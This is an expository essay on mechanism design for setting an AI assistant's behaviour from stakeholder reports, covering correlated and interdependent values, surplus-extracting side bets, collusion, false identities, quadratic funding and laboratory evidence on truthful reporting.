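Two patient associations may want similar things from a medical assistant, and one may also know something about overdoses that would change the other's mind. People call both situations correlation, but they affect mechanisms differently. Similar preferences make the associations' values correlated but still private, so the pivotal mechanism remains strategyproof. When one association has evidence that would change the other's mind, their values are interdependent, and the mechanism is no longer guaranteed to be strategyproof.

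### Correlated private values

Correlation breaks revenue equivalence. The earlier argument assumed that a bidder who imitates someone with a lower value makes the same average payment as the person imitated. That remains true in a first-price auction, where the winner pays their own bid. But in a second-price auction, Alice pays Bob's bid when she wins. If their values are positively correlated, Bob's value tends to be higher when Alice's is 0.8 than when it is 0.6. So if Alice's value is 0.8 and she bids 0.6, she pays more on average when she wins than she would if her value were 0.6. Shading her bid therefore gains her less, and the seller keeps more. Paul Milgrom and Robert Weber generalised this in 1982 as the linkage principle, under which a seller earns more on average by tying the price more closely to information correlated with the winner's value.

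Bayesian mechanisms that balance the budget are also at risk. One example is the expected-externality mechanism, which d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet introduced in 1979. It pays each participant the average value that the others get from the decision, given that participant's report, and collects the money from the others.

Suppose two stakeholders each value direct answers at either 20 or −10, with equal probability, and the assistant answers directly unless both report −10. Each stakeholder is paid the average value that the other gets from the assistant's decision, given the stakeholder's own report. Reporting 20 guarantees direct answers, which are worth 5 to the other on average, so the stakeholder receives 5. Reporting −10 leads to direct answers only if the other reports 20, which is worth 10 to the other on average, so the stakeholder receives 10. Each also funds the other's payment,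 but its own report can't change that amount. If the values are independent, then before subtracting that amount, a stakeholder with a value of 20 gets an average of 20 + 5 = 25 by being honest and 10 + 10 = 20 by reporting −10.

Now suppose that the two stakeholders have the same value 80% of the time. A stakeholder with a value of 20 can report −10, rely on the other to secure direct answers, and get 16 + 10 = 26, which is more than the 25 from being honest. Recalculating the payments with the correct probabilities removes this incentive to lie but creates one for a stakeholder with a value of −10. A report of 20 then earns 14 and a report of −10 earns 4, so that stakeholder gets −10 + 14 = 4 by lying and −2 + 4 = 2 by being honest.

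### Crémer and McLean's side bets

A designer can also exploit correlated preferences. Cremer and McLean (1988), in *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions*, showed exactly when a seller can earn as much as if it knew every bidder's value.

Suppose a developer offers two clinics a custom feature that is worth either 10 or 4 to each. Each clinic expects the other to have the same value as itself with probability q. The developer would like to charge each clinic its full value, but a clinic with a value of 10 could then report 4 and save 6. To deter this, the developer attaches a bet to every report of 4. If q is 0.8, the clinic receives 2 when the other clinic also reports 4 and pays 8 when the other reports 10. For an honest clinic the bet is fair:

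0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 8 = 0.

A clinic whose value is really 10 expects the other to report 10 as well, so for that clinic the bet is worth

0.2 × 2 − 0.8 × 8 = −6.

This cancels the gain from lying, and slightly higher stakes would make lying worse than telling the truth. The developer then collects each clinic's full value on average.

Even a faint correlation is enough in theory, but the bets get larger as it weakens. The amounts the clinic can win and lose have to add up to 6/(2q − 1), so no bet works if q is exactly 0.5. If q is 0.51, the clinic has to receive 147 or pay 153 to deter a lie worth 6.

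Honesty can even remain a dominant strategy with the bet in place. In *Maximizing Revenue with Limited Correlation*, Albert, Conitzer and Lopomo describe the original construction as a VCG mechanism combined with a lottery. In the example, the developer could charge both clinics 4 and give them the same bet, whatever they report. A clinic with a value of 10 would gain 6 from the feature and expect to lose 6 on the bet, while a clinic with a value of 4 would expect to break even on both. Neither could gain by lying, because neither could influence its own price or bet.

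With more types, the designer needs a bet for each type that is fair given that type's beliefs and unfavourable given any other type's. Lopomo, Rigotti and Shannon (2021), in *Detectability, Duality, and Surplus Extraction*, set out the standard argument that such bets exist if no type's beliefs are a mixture of the others'. McAfee and Reny extended the result to infinitely many types, where the designer can take all but an arbitrarily small part of everyone's gain.

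An AI developer probably doesn't want to take everything its stakeholders gain, but correlation between their preferences has other uses. Masaki Aoyagi found in 1998 that with finitely many correlated types, a mechanism can be efficient, incentive compatible and budget balanced all at once.

### Objections to the bets

Economists commonly regard Crémer and McLean's result as too good to be true. The most obvious objection is the size of the losses. When q is 0.51, an honest clinic with a value of 4 loses 153 on the bet 49% of the time. A risk-averse clinic would stay away, and a clinic with limited funds couldn't pay. Albert and colleagues cite an earlier proof by Lopomo that full extraction is generally impossible if the mechanism may never leave an honest bidder with a loss. In *Uncertainty and Robustness of Surplus Extraction*, Lopomo, Rigotti and Shannon (2020) give collusion and competition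 between sellers as further reasons for failure. Two clinics that collude by agreeing to report 4, for example, both win their bets. *Extraction of the surplus in standard auctions* (2003) shows that full extraction also fails when payments depend only on the bids, as they do in most familiar auctions.

The developer also has to know the clinics' beliefs precisely. Each percentage point of error in q changes the value of the bet by 0.1 when q is 0.8, but by 3 when q is 0.51. If the developer believes q is 0.51 but it is really 0.5, an honest clinic with a value of 4 loses 3 on average, and a clinic with a value of 10 gains 3 by lying.

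Zvika Neeman raised the more basic objection that bets separate types by their beliefs, so they can't separate two clinics that have different values but the same expectations about everyone else. Heifetz and Neeman (2006), in *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design*, argued that this is the normal case. Earlier work had found full extraction to be generic, meaning it is possible for nearly all probability distributions over a fixed number of types. Heifetz and Neeman considered families of distributions in which a mixture of any two members is also a member. If even one member contains types with different values and the same beliefs, full extraction is generically impossible, because any mixture that includes that member also includes its inseparable types.

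Paulo Barelli and, separately, Yi-Chun Chen and Siyang Xiong replied that the answer depends on what "generic" means. Heifetz and Neeman used a definition based on measure. Under a topological definition, beliefs do generically determine values, and Chen and Xiong showed that full extraction is then generic too.

A developer can't learn much about any particular group of stakeholders from this dispute. A more useful result comes from *Assessing the Robustness of Cremer-McLean with Automated Mechanism Design*, in which Albert, Conitzer and Lopomo (2015) computed the best possible revenue when several values go with the same beliefs. As the number of such values grew, revenue quickly fell to what the seller could earn with a simple reserve price. Lopomo and colleagues' 2020 paper is a little more encouraging, since it proves that full extraction remains possible if the designer's uncertainty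 about beliefs is small enough. But a developer asking about a new AI behaviour has no history for estimating how stakeholders' values are correlated, so its uncertainty is unlikely to be small.

### When one stakeholder knows what others need to know

Suppose now that a rural clinic gains 20 from direct answers about medication doses, whether overdoses are rare or common. A patients' association gains 30 from such answers if overdoses are rare but loses 30 if they are common. The poison centre loses 10 if overdoses are rare and 40 if they are common, and only it knows which is true.

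Under the pivotal mechanism, the association no longer has a dominant strategy. Suppose the clinic reports 20 and the centre reports −10. If the centre is honest, overdoses are rare, and the association should report something above −10 to get direct answers for free. But if the centre would report −10 even when overdoses were common, the association might do better to report less than −10 and pay 10 to block a policy that would cost it 30. The other two reports are the same in both cases, so the association's best response depends on how the centre's report relates to the overdose rate.

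The developer could aim for a weaker guarantee, that honesty is best for each stakeholder if the others are honest, whatever the others turn out to know. Economists call this ex post incentive compatibility. To get it, the developer might ask the centre whether overdoses are common, use the reply to work out everyone's values, and charge VCG payments. But this gives the centre a reason to lie. If overdoses are rare, an honest report leads to direct answers and leaves the centre 10 worse off. If the centre claims that overdoses are common, the developer calculates that direct answers would leave the other two a net 10 worse off. It therefore chooses referral and charges the centre nothing, because referral seems to benefit the others. The centre's report now affects its charge through the developer's estimate of the harm to others, not only through the decision.

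If the centre's only secret is what it knows about overdoses, the developer can solve the problem by paying it 25 whenever the assistant answers directly. The centre then gains 15 from direct answers if overdoses are rare and loses 15 if they are common, so it does best by telling the truth. Any payment between 10 and 40 would work.

This stops working if the developer doesn't know how much the centre dislikes direct answers for other reasons. A centre might lose 40 because overdoses are common, or because it doesn't have enough staff to answer extra calls, even though overdoses are rare. Direct answers are efficient in the second case, where the total is 30 + 20 − 40 = 10, but not in the first, where it is −30 + 20 − 40 = −50. But the centre loses the same amount in both cases, so if it also expects the same reports from everyone else, it will respond the same way to any payments based on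 reports.

In *Efficient Design with Interdependent Valuations*, Jehiel and Moldovanu (2001) proved a general version of this. They assume quasi-linear utility and information that is independent across participants. If at least one participant's information has two or more dimensions and affects other people's values, an efficient mechanism can satisfy even Bayesian incentive compatibility only in exceptional cases. They don't require budget balance or voluntary participation, so neither constraint causes the result.

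The condition for an exception compares a participant's interests with society's. Suppose that each unit of good news about answers with a warning raises the centre's value for that policy by 1 and everyone's total value by 3, while each unit of good news about direct answers raises the centre's value by 1 and the total by 2. One unit of good news about each policy leaves the centre's preference between them unchanged, so no payment can make it act differently, but the total shifts by 1 in favour of the warning. This conflict is avoided only if the two ratios, here 1 to 1 for the centre and 3 to 2 for everyone, are equal. They are equal when values are private, because one participant's news then affects nobody else's value, but otherwise they would match only by coincidence.

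When each participant's information is one-dimensional, Jehiel and Moldovanu can achieve efficiency if news that favours one option over another for the participant also favours it for society. They don't need the information to be independent across participants. Even with more dimensions, their theorem rules out only perfect efficiency, and the loss could be small if each stakeholder's evidence hardly affects the others' values.

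A designer who insists on ex post incentive compatibility can achieve even less. *The Limits of ex post Implementation* (Jehiel, Meyer-ter-Vehn and colleagues, 2006) considers deterministic rules in settings where participants can pay one another, values are interdependent and information is multidimensional. For generic value functions, the only ex post incentive-compatible rules choose the same option whatever anyone reports. The developer could always refer users to a pharmacist or always answer directly, but couldn't use any of the stakeholders' information. This result holds whether or not that information is independent across stakeholders, because ex post incentive compatibility doesn't depend on probabilities.

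These theorems don't rule out some weaker guarantees. In *Posterior Implementation versus Ex-Post Implementation* (2007), the same four economists give an example that works if each strategy only has to be best given the information the mechanism reveals. *Efficient Auction Mechanisms with Interdependent Valuations and Multidimensional Signals* drops the independence assumption instead. It supplements a Vickrey auction with payments to the bidders, which can be very small if each bidder is "informationally small", meaning roughly that one bidder's evidence adds little to everyone else's. That is true of a single user among thousands, but not of a poison centre with the only overdose records.

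### Charging people after the evidence arrives

The centre's lie works because the developer relies on the centre to estimate the harm that the lie causes. *Data-Driven Mechanism Design* (Bergemann, Bojko and colleagues, 2024) removes this problem by delaying the final payments. Stakeholders report their preferences and evidence, the developer makes the decision, and it calculates the payments only after getting independent data about the facts in dispute.

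Suppose that overdoses are rare but the centre claims they are common, so the assistant refers users to pharmacists. The developer later learns the truth, sees that the clinic and the association lost 50 between them, and charges the centre 50. The centre no longer gains by lying to avoid a loss of 10, or even 40. If overdoses really are common, the centre's warning saves the other two a net 10, and the developer pays the centre 10. The developer can therefore distinguish the understaffed centre from the one with alarming records, which it could not do with payments based only on reports.

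An example from Bergemann and colleagues separates payment for information from payment for influence. Suppose two stakeholders help choose how cautious the assistant should be. Each wants the level that the evidence supports plus a private adjustment, and its loss is the square of the distance between the chosen level and that ideal. The efficient level is the best estimate from the combined evidence plus the average of the two adjustments. Bergemann and colleagues prove that no mechanism based on reports alone can achieve this level while making honesty optimal ex post, even though a single number describes each stakeholder's preference and another describes its evidence.

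When later data are available, each stakeholder pays a quarter of the squared difference between the adjustments the two stakeholders want. Each also receives the square of the amount its evidence moved the estimate. If the association wants 1 level less than the evidence supports and the centre wants 3 levels more, the difference is 4, so each pays 4 for influence. If the centre's records move the estimate from 4 to 7, the centre receives 9 for information and ends up with 5. The developer may therefore have to pay out more than it collects.

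Bergemann and colleagues apply this to language models. Each participant has a reward function for the model's replies and holds data that could improve them. As in MOSAIC, the platform weighs total reward against distance from its usual model. The platform later learns about users' needs from their clicks, follow-up questions and time spent. Participants pay for pulling the model toward their own interests and are paid for making its replies more accurate.

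The strength of the guarantee depends on the data. If the platform eventually learns the true facts, honesty is best for each participant when the others are honest. An estimate that is correct on average is enough if everyone's reward is linear in the quantity being estimated. Otherwise, errors can distort the charges. For instance, if harm grows with the square of the overdose rate and the true rate is 2, an estimate that is equally likely to be 1 or 3 is correct on average, but the average estimated harm is 5 instead of 4. With more data, the possible gain from lying shrinks at about the same rate as the error in the estimate. Participants must also be risk neutral, since they report before they know what they will pay.

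A harder problem is that a decision can prevent the developer from collecting the data it needs. Bergemann and colleagues describe this problem in advertising, where a platform can't observe how often users would have clicked on an advertisement it didn't show. Their possible remedy is to show the losing advertisement occasionally and scale up the payments tied to its clicks. If it appears 1% of the time, those payments are multiplied by 100. A medical assistant that refers everyone to a pharmacist would likewise produce no data on direct answers, but giving some patients dangerous answers as an experiment would be hard to justify.

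The mechanism also fails if stakeholders care about one another's preferences as well as their evidence. For example, an association might defer to the poison centre's moral judgment about acceptable risk. The centre's stated preferences would then directly change the association's value, and nobody could use a later count of overdoses to check whether the centre had stated them honestly.

### The winner's curse

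All these mechanisms assume that stakeholders draw the right conclusions from what others know. Under the pivotal mechanism, the association would have to recognize that its report can change the outcome to direct answers only if the other reports add up to less than zero. With honest reports, this happens only when overdoses are common. If the association reports 25, it will therefore pay 20 for direct answers exactly when they cause it 30 in harm.

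Economists have studied this mistake mostly in common-value auctions, where an item is worth the same to every bidder but nobody knows how much. Each bidder estimates the value, and the winner has usually overestimated it. Bidders who don't allow for this tend to lose money, which is known as the winner's curse. Three petroleum engineers, Capen, Clapp and Campbell, claimed in 1971 that it explained oil companies' poor returns on offshore leases. Their claim is hard to test with field data, because firms may overbid for other reasons.

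Kagel (2003), in *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse*, reviews the laboratory evidence. In the first experiment, Max Bazerman and William Samuelson asked MBA students at Boston University, in groups of 4 to 26, to bid for the value of jars of coins and paper clips. Each jar was worth $8.00. The students' estimates averaged $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01, so winners lost $2.01 on average. However, the students had no practice, and a few extremely high bids strongly affected the result.

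Kagel and various co-authors therefore gave bidders practice rounds, cash balances and full feedback after each auction. The computer drew a value at random and gave each bidder a private estimate within a known distance of it. Bidders could always avoid losses by bidding the lowest value consistent with their estimate. Winners still lost an average of $2.57 over their first nine auctions, whereas risk-neutral bidders in equilibrium would have earned $1.90. The winner made a profit in only 17% of auctions, and 41% of participants went bankrupt.

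Experience helped, but it didn't carry over well to larger groups. *The Winner's Curse and Public Information in Common Value Auctions* (Kagel and Levin, 1986) tested people who had already been in at least one such experiment. In groups of three or four, winners earned $4.32 on average, against a predicted $7.48. In groups of six or seven, they lost $0.54, against a predicted profit of $4.82. The highest estimate is more misleading when there are more rivals, so bidders should have become more cautious, but they bid more aggressively.

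The same experiment tested the linkage principle by announcing the lowest private estimate. In theory, this should raise revenue. Bidders assume that their own estimate is the highest, because their bid matters only in that case. The announcement tends to raise the valuations of those who were wrong, so they bid more, and the bidder with the highest estimate has to bid more to compete. Revenue did rise among bidders who had learned to avoid the winner's curse, but it fell among those who hadn't, because the announcement corrected their overestimates. A developer that publishes evidence to improve stakeholders' reports could therefore move those reports in either direction.

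Risk aversion doesn't explain the winner's curse. Holt and Sherman (2000), in *Risk Aversion and the Winner's Curse*, designed an auction whose equilibrium doesn't depend on the bidders' attitudes to risk, and their subjects still suffered the curse.

Another possible explanation is that people misjudge their rivals. Charness and Levin (2009), in *The Origin of the Winner's Curse*, tested this by removing the rivals. Participants bid for a card with a hidden value between 0 and 100. If the bid was at least as high as the value, they paid the bid and received one and a half times the value. If a bid of 60 succeeds, the value is at most 60 and averages 30, so the bidder receives 45 on average and loses 15. Any successful bid loses a quarter of its amount on average, so the best choice is to bid nothing. In earlier versions with a human seller, people typically bid between 50 and 75. Charness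 and Levin found that the winner's curse persisted without a seller, and to a substantial degree even when the card could have only two values. When they presented the choices as simple lotteries, about 80% of participants chose correctly. People seem able to judge the gamble when it is laid out for them, but have trouble working out what a winning bid would imply about the card's value.

Difficulty with this kind of reasoning may not be the only problem in real auctions, since Koch and Penczynski find that bidders also form poor beliefs about one another. Bergemann and colleagues' mechanism would spare stakeholders most of this work, because the developer combines the evidence for them. They would still have to believe that reporting their evidence honestly was in their interest.

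Professional experience only partly protects bidders from the winner's curse. Kagel notes that construction executives suffered from it in the laboratory too. Charness and Levin cite a study by Glenn Harrison and John List in which experienced traders mostly avoided it in familiar roles but often fell for it in unfamiliar ones. Most stakeholders would be new to bidding over how an AI system should behave.

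## Groups of stakeholders who want the same thing

In a strategyproof mechanism, no stakeholder can gain by misreporting on its own, but a group may still gain by misreporting together. A mechanism is weakly group strategyproof if no group can misreport so that every member gains. It is strongly group strategyproof if no group can misreport so that at least one member gains and none loses. The strong form also rules out cases where one member misreports to help another without gaining or losing anything itself.

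### Two allies against a poison centre

Suppose two patients' associations would each gain 5 if a medical assistant gave direct answers about doses, and a poison centre would lose 40. Honest reports add up to −30, so under the pivotal mechanism the decision is no. If each association reports 100 instead, the total is 160 and the decision is yes. Neither association pays, because the decision would be yes even without its report. Each gains 5 and the centre loses 40, so total welfare falls by 30. The centre could block direct answers by reporting a loss of more than 200, but it would have to pay 200 to avoid a loss of 40.

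Both associations have to exaggerate for both to gain. If only one reports 100, the total is 65 and the decision is still yes, but the other two reports add up to −35, so the association that exaggerated pays 35 for something worth 5 to it. Its ally gets direct answers for free, because an association's exaggeration protects only its ally from a charge. An association that is sure its ally will report 100 gets 5 whether it reports 5 or 100 itself, so it has no reason to break the agreement and no selfish reason to keep it. If it doubts its ally, it should report its true value of 5.

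The allies also have to guess what the centre will report. If it reports −150, the decision is yes but each association owes 50. Green and Laffont (1979) point out this risk with a similar example in *On Coalition Incentive Compatibility*.

They also prove that if a mechanism always chooses the outcome with the highest total value and is strategyproof for individuals, some group can manipulate it. This remains true even if the designer considers only groups of one particular size. Developers usually don't know who is allied with whom. A developer that did know could treat each alliance as one participant, so the two associations would have a joint value of 10 and would have to pay 40 for a yes.

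In *Robustly Coalition-Proof Incentive Mechanisms for Public Good Provision are Voting Mechanisms*, Bierbrauer and Hellwig (2015) ask which mechanisms can resist manipulation by groups as well as individuals. In one example, ten people consider a project that costs 4 per person. Seven value it at 3 and three value it at 10. The total value of 51 exceeds the cost of 40, so the project goes ahead, everyone pays 4, and the seven lose 1 each. One of the seven can't change this alone by reporting a value of 0, but if all seven report 0, the total falls to 30, the project is cancelled and nobody pays.

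They prove that to prevent this, whatever participants believe about each other, a mechanism that treats participants alike must count how many people favour each option and ignore how much they care. The result doesn't depend on unusually powerful groups, since it assumes that members can't pay each other and that any agreement has to survive defections by some of its members.

That leaves the developer with a vote, though it need not require a simple majority. In the example with the two associations, majority voting gives the same harmful yes as their collusion, so using it to resist groups doesn't help the poison centre.

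### Losing bidders and false identities

Auctions have the same weakness. Ausubel and Milgrom, in *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*, describe a VCG auction of two spectrum licences. One bidder will pay $2 billion for the pair and nothing for a single licence. Two others value one licence each at $0.5 billion, so they should lose. But if each of them bids $2 billion, they win a licence each and pay nothing, because either bid alone matches the large bidder's offer for the pair.

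A single company can do this by bidding under two names. Ausubel and Milgrom show that neither trick works if the licences are substitutes for every bidder, as they would be if the large bidder offered $1 billion for each licence separately. That condition offers no protection when stakeholders are choosing a shared AI policy, because each supporter's report helps all the others.

Even a second-price auction for one item helps bidders collude. *Bidder collusion* (2006) shows that a cartel that can't control its members' bids can still end competition among them in a second-price auction, but not in a first-price auction. Suppose Alice values an item at 0.9, Bob values it at 0.8, and they agree that Bob will bid nothing. In a second-price auction, Alice can safely bid 0.9 and pay 0. If Bob cheated and outbid her, he would have to pay 0.9, which is more than the item is worth to him. In a first-price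 auction, Alice has to bid low to benefit from the agreement, and Bob can then outbid her.

False identities are more dangerous than alliances because someone using several accounts doesn't need to trust anyone else. A patients' association with a value of 5 could open a second account, report 100 from each and get direct answers for free. A mechanism is false-name-proof if nobody can gain by using several identities. *Coexistence of Utilitarian Efficiency and False-name-proofness in Social Choice* (Lesca, Todo and Yokoo, 2014) proves that, for almost all kinds of preferences, no such mechanism can both maximise total value and leave every participant at least as well off as if it had not taken part. It also presents two mechanisms that work if participation is compulsory.

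Groups can also use extra identities to overstate their size. In the earlier fine-tuning example, an honest association ends up with 0.69 after its VCG-style charge. If it claims to be twice its size, the charge rises and it ends up with only 0.63. But if it registers as two groups, each reporting the association's true size and preferences, the model shifts just as far, the two charges total only 0.11, and the association ends up with 0.75. The guarantee that groups will report their size honestly therefore depends on the provider knowing which groups are separate.

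Checking everyone's identity would solve this, but it may be expensive or intrusive. In *Limited Verification of Identities to Induce False-Name-Proofness*, Conitzer proposes checking only whether certain sets of reports come from different people, and discarding some reports if they don't. In the example with two accounts, the developer would only need to check whether the two reports of 100 come from different people.

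### Why medians resist groups on one scale but not on several

When the developer adopts the median of stakeholders' favourite levels of caution, no group can misreport so that every member gains. With the earlier favourites of 2, 3 and 9, the median is 3. To raise it, a group has to include someone whose favourite is 3 or lower, and that person would lose. The same argument applies to lowering it. Hervé Moulin proved this in 1980 for single-peaked preferences. But the median rule doesn't protect against false identities. With two extra accounts, the stakeholder at 9 can make the median 9. Lesca and colleagues cite a finding that, without payments, adopting the lowest favourite (or, by symmetry, the highest) is essentially the only false-name-proof rule on a line, and it can produce very low welfare.

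Resistance to groups disappears when there are several scales. Savaglio and Vannucci (2014), in *Strategy-Proofness and Single Peakedness in Bounded Distributive Lattices*, prove that rules which resist individuals no longer automatically resist groups in a large class of such settings. The reason is that stakeholders can trade. Suppose the developer takes separate medians for caution and for the length of answers:

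| | Favourite caution | Favourite length | Cost per point of caution | Cost per point of length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Association | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Clinic | 8 | 8 | 1 | 3 |
| Poison centre | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |

When everyone reports honestly, both medians are 5, and the association and the clinic each lose 12. If the association and the clinic both report 2 for caution and 8 for length, those become the medians. Each then loses only 6, but the centre loses 18, so the total loss rises from 24 to 30. Such trades can also lower the total loss, as this one would if the centre cared a third as much.

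This agreement is harder to keep than the one between the two associations. If the association breaks its promise and reports 2 for length, the median length returns to 5 and the association's loss falls from 6 to 3. The clinic can also reduce its loss by breaking its promise. According to Bierbrauer and Hellwig, medians on several scales resist groups whose agreements must survive such defections. The danger therefore comes mainly from groups that can enforce a deal. The Pessimistic Median, the training method that takes a separate median for each feature, is guaranteed only against one labeler deviating at a time.

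### Do large numbers help?

An AI system may have millions of stakeholders, and one report among millions rarely changes anything. Eduardo Azevedo and Eric Budish use this idea to define a weaker guarantee, strategyproofness in the large, which requires that the most anyone can gain on average by misreporting shrinks to zero as the number of participants grows. The definition assumes that the other participants' reports are drawn independently from the same distribution.

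Suppose a million stakeholders have independent values for a policy, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Their total then has a standard deviation of 1,000. The developer adds up their reports, which must be between −10 and 10, and charges nobody. A supporter with a value of 1 who reports 10 raises the chance of a yes by less than 0.4 percentage points. That is worth less than 0.004 to the supporter, so many people wouldn't bother to lie.

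Suppose 100 supporters, each with a value of 1, follow the same instructions. The decision is yes 54% of the time if they report honestly and 84% of the time if they all report 10. This increase is worth 0.30 to each of them, although they make up only one in ten thousand stakeholders. Pivotal charges would hardly deter them, because each member would pay only about 0.01 on average.

Green and Laffont have a more reassuring result for small groups. They show that, in a large population, each member of a group should report the group's total value as their own. Two members with values of 1 should each report 2, which in the example gains each of them only about 0.0002. They conclude that the gain per member becomes negligible for groups smaller than the sixth root of the population, which is ten people in a population of one million.

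But their calculation finds only the best moderate lie. If the developer doesn't limit reports, two people can each report 10,000. They will get a yes almost every time and pay only if everyone else's reports total less than −10,000, which is ten standard deviations below the average. Having many stakeholders therefore protects the pivotal mechanism only if the developer caps reports or can punish absurd ones.

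Green and Laffont argue that larger groups would have trouble enforcing their agreements and would be easy to spot or infiltrate. This is plausible for strangers who would have to find each other, but less so for companies, unions and patients' associations, which already exist and can tell their members what to report. Having many participants helps when they decide separately, but a million accounts may represent far fewer separate decisions.

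Shared preferences also weaken guarantees that improve with the number of labelers, even if everyone is honest. Kleine Buening and colleagues bound one part of their mechanism's welfare loss by a term inversely proportional to the square root of that number. If 1,000 labelers come from 20 organisations and everyone within an organisation has the same preferences, the median is based on only 20 independent positions. That part of the bound should then be about seven times larger than it would be with 1,000 independent labelers.

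### Quadratic voting and funding

In quadratic voting, proposed by Steven Lalley and Glen Weyl, participants pay the square of the number of votes they buy, so one vote costs 1 credit and ten cost 100. Each extra vote costs more than the last, so people who care more buy more votes, but dominating the result is expensive. This reasoning assumes that voters act separately.

*Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (2025) shows how two voters who support different projects can gain by colluding. With 100 credits, each voter can buy ten votes for their own project. If both voters instead spend 50 credits on each project, each project gets 2√50, or 14.1, votes. The trade multiplies their voting power by √2 without using more credits, and a group of n people with n projects could multiply it by √n. But if one voter breaks the deal while the other keeps it, the defector's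 project gets 17.1 votes and the partner's gets 7.1.

Quadratic funding applies the same idea to donations. A project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions, and a matching fund pays the difference. A hundred people who give 1 each raise 10,000, while one person who gives 100 raises only 100. This makes posing as many donors very profitable. *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* (Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl, 2018) considers a cautious version that gives the quadratic formula a weight of only 10%. Even then, someone who gives 1 to their own project under each of 20 names pays 20 and gets back at least 40.

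Real groups find this harder. If 100 people give $1,000 each to a sham project, the cautious version pays out about $1 million, or about $10,000 per member. But a member who secretly gives nothing saves $1,000 and loses only about $200 of their share. Buterin and colleagues conclude that such a cartel will probably fall apart unless it can monitor and punish its members. They therefore regard fraud as the more devastating threat and collusion as the subtler one. They recommend identity checks and audits of small groups that receive a lot of money.

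Repetition makes cartels more stable. *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements* (2020) gives an example in which a cheater gets 1.9 times the usual payoff once, but loses the benefits of collusion in every later round. Members do better by staying loyal if they value a payoff in the next round at least about half as much as one today. An AI developer that consults the same stakeholders every few months would create these conditions.

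Another proposal is to discount contributions from people who often support the same things. If two people give a and b, the formula pays

(√a + √b)² = a + b + 2√(ab),

so the match is the last term. With more contributors, it is the sum of such terms over all pairs. In 2019 Vitalik Buterin proposed multiplying each pair's term by M/(M + S), where S is the sum of √(ab) over every project the two people both fund, and M is a constant. Suppose two people each give 25 to each of four projects. Their usual match is 200 in total. If M is 25, it falls to 40, and it can never exceed 50, however many projects they support together. However, 20 false accounts make 190 pairs, so the discount limits fraud without ending it.

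The discount also can't distinguish collusion from honest agreement. Patients with the same disease may support the same policies because they have the same needs, and the formula would give their support less weight. *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements* finds that the subsidy is largest when people divide their money among projects in the same way, so the discount cuts the payments that make quadratic funding attractive to communities. Buterin and colleagues acknowledge the paradox that quadratic funding is meant to build communities but works as intended only if strong ties don't already exist. A discount would also give allies a reason to hide what they have in common, for example by supporting a few policies they don't care about.

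## Do people report honestly when honesty is their best strategy?

Even a stakeholder with no allies, budget limit or aversion to risk has to recognize that honesty is its best strategy. Economists test whether people do by telling volunteers, usually students, exactly what each outcome is worth to them, paying them according to the outcome, and counting how often their reports match the assigned values. Most real stakeholders don't know their own values this precisely.

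### Overbidding in second-price auctions

In a second-price auction, the best strategy is to bid one's true value, but John Kagel, Ronald Harstad and Dan Levin found in 1987 that laboratory bidders tend to bid more. In their Japanese article *Secure Implementation*, Saijo and Yamato (2007) summarize that study and later second-price auction experiments by Kagel and Levin (1993) and Harstad (2000) as showing that people seldom bid their true values. In *A strategy-proof mechanism should be announced to be strategy-proof*, Masuda, Sakai and colleagues (2019) found a truth-telling rate of only 20% in a multi-unit version of the auction when bidders received no advice.

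Overbidding looks attractive because a higher bid wins more often and doesn't change the price in any auction the bidder would have won anyway. It also costs little on average. Suppose Alice's value is 0.6 and Bob bids his own value, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If Alice bids 0.7, she loses money only when Bob's bid falls between 0.6 and 0.7. That happens in one auction in ten, and when it does, she loses 0.05 on average, so her expected profit drops from 0.18 to 0.175. In the other nine auctions she gets the same result as an honest bidder, so she can't learn from them that overbidding is a mistake.

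Finding the right bid by reasoning also takes some effort. Zhang (2026), in *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement*, gives the example of a bidder who values an object at $3.50 and can bid only whole dollars, with no sale if the top bids tie. The best bid is $4. To see that it beats $7, the bidder must notice that the two bids lead to different results only if the highest rival bid is $4, $5 or $6, and then check each case.

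### The pivotal mechanism in the laboratory

The pivotal mechanism resembles decisions about AI more closely than an auction does, because everyone has to live with the same outcome. In *Experiments with the Pivot Process for Providing Public Goods*, Attiyeh, Franciosi and Isaac (2000) explained its rules to groups of five or ten people, each of whom knew only their own value. *The Pivotal Mechanism Versus the Voluntary Contribution Mechanism* (Homma, Shen and colleagues, 2018) reviews earlier work and reports that fewer than 10% of the reports in that experiment were honest. Attiyeh and colleagues had expected some failure, but much less than this. They could not say what caused it, and wrote that they "do not believe that the pivot mechanism warrants further practical consideration".

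In *Can the Pivotal Mechanism Induce Truth-Telling?*, Kawagoe and Mori (2001) suspected that people couldn't see the whole pattern of payoffs from the rules alone. They gave some participants a payoff table, which lists what a person would earn for each combination of their own report and the others' reports. Honest reports rose from 16% to 47% with the table.

Kawagoe and Mori's explanation starts from how weak the incentive is. They point out that whatever the others report, some false report does just as well as the honest one. In the running example, any report above 20 earned the patients' association the same 10. If the other reports had added up to −50, any report below 50 would have earned it nothing. Honesty stands out only to someone who compares payoffs across all the possible totals of the others' reports, and a payoff table makes that comparison much easier.

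Soyama and Mori (2007) simplified the decision under the pivotal mechanism as far as they could. Each decision involved a student and one other participant, whose reports the experimenters had set in advance in a spreadsheet. Values and reports could only be 3, 9 or 15. If the two reports covered the cost of a project, it went ahead and each participant paid half the cost, plus a pivotal charge if their report had changed the outcome. The students earned 100 yen per point.

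Four of the ten students consistently made the mistake of behaving as though the pivotal charge didn't exist. Suppose the project costs 22 and a student values it at 9. The student's share is 11, so the project would leave them 2 worse off. If the other participant reports 15, the student can stop the project by reporting 3, but doing so triggers a charge of 4, so they lose 4 instead of 2.

Soyama and Mori then changed the cost to 20. In the same situation, an honest student now loses 1 and a student who ignores the charge loses 5, so the mistake costs 4 instead of 2. Only one student still ignored the charge, and honest reports rose from 66% to 82%. In a parallel case, where the mistake was to report too much, honest reports rose from 74% to 88% when the mistake became costlier. This suggests people take more care when mistakes are costlier. But the same students faced the costlier mistakes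 in the second half of the experiment, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

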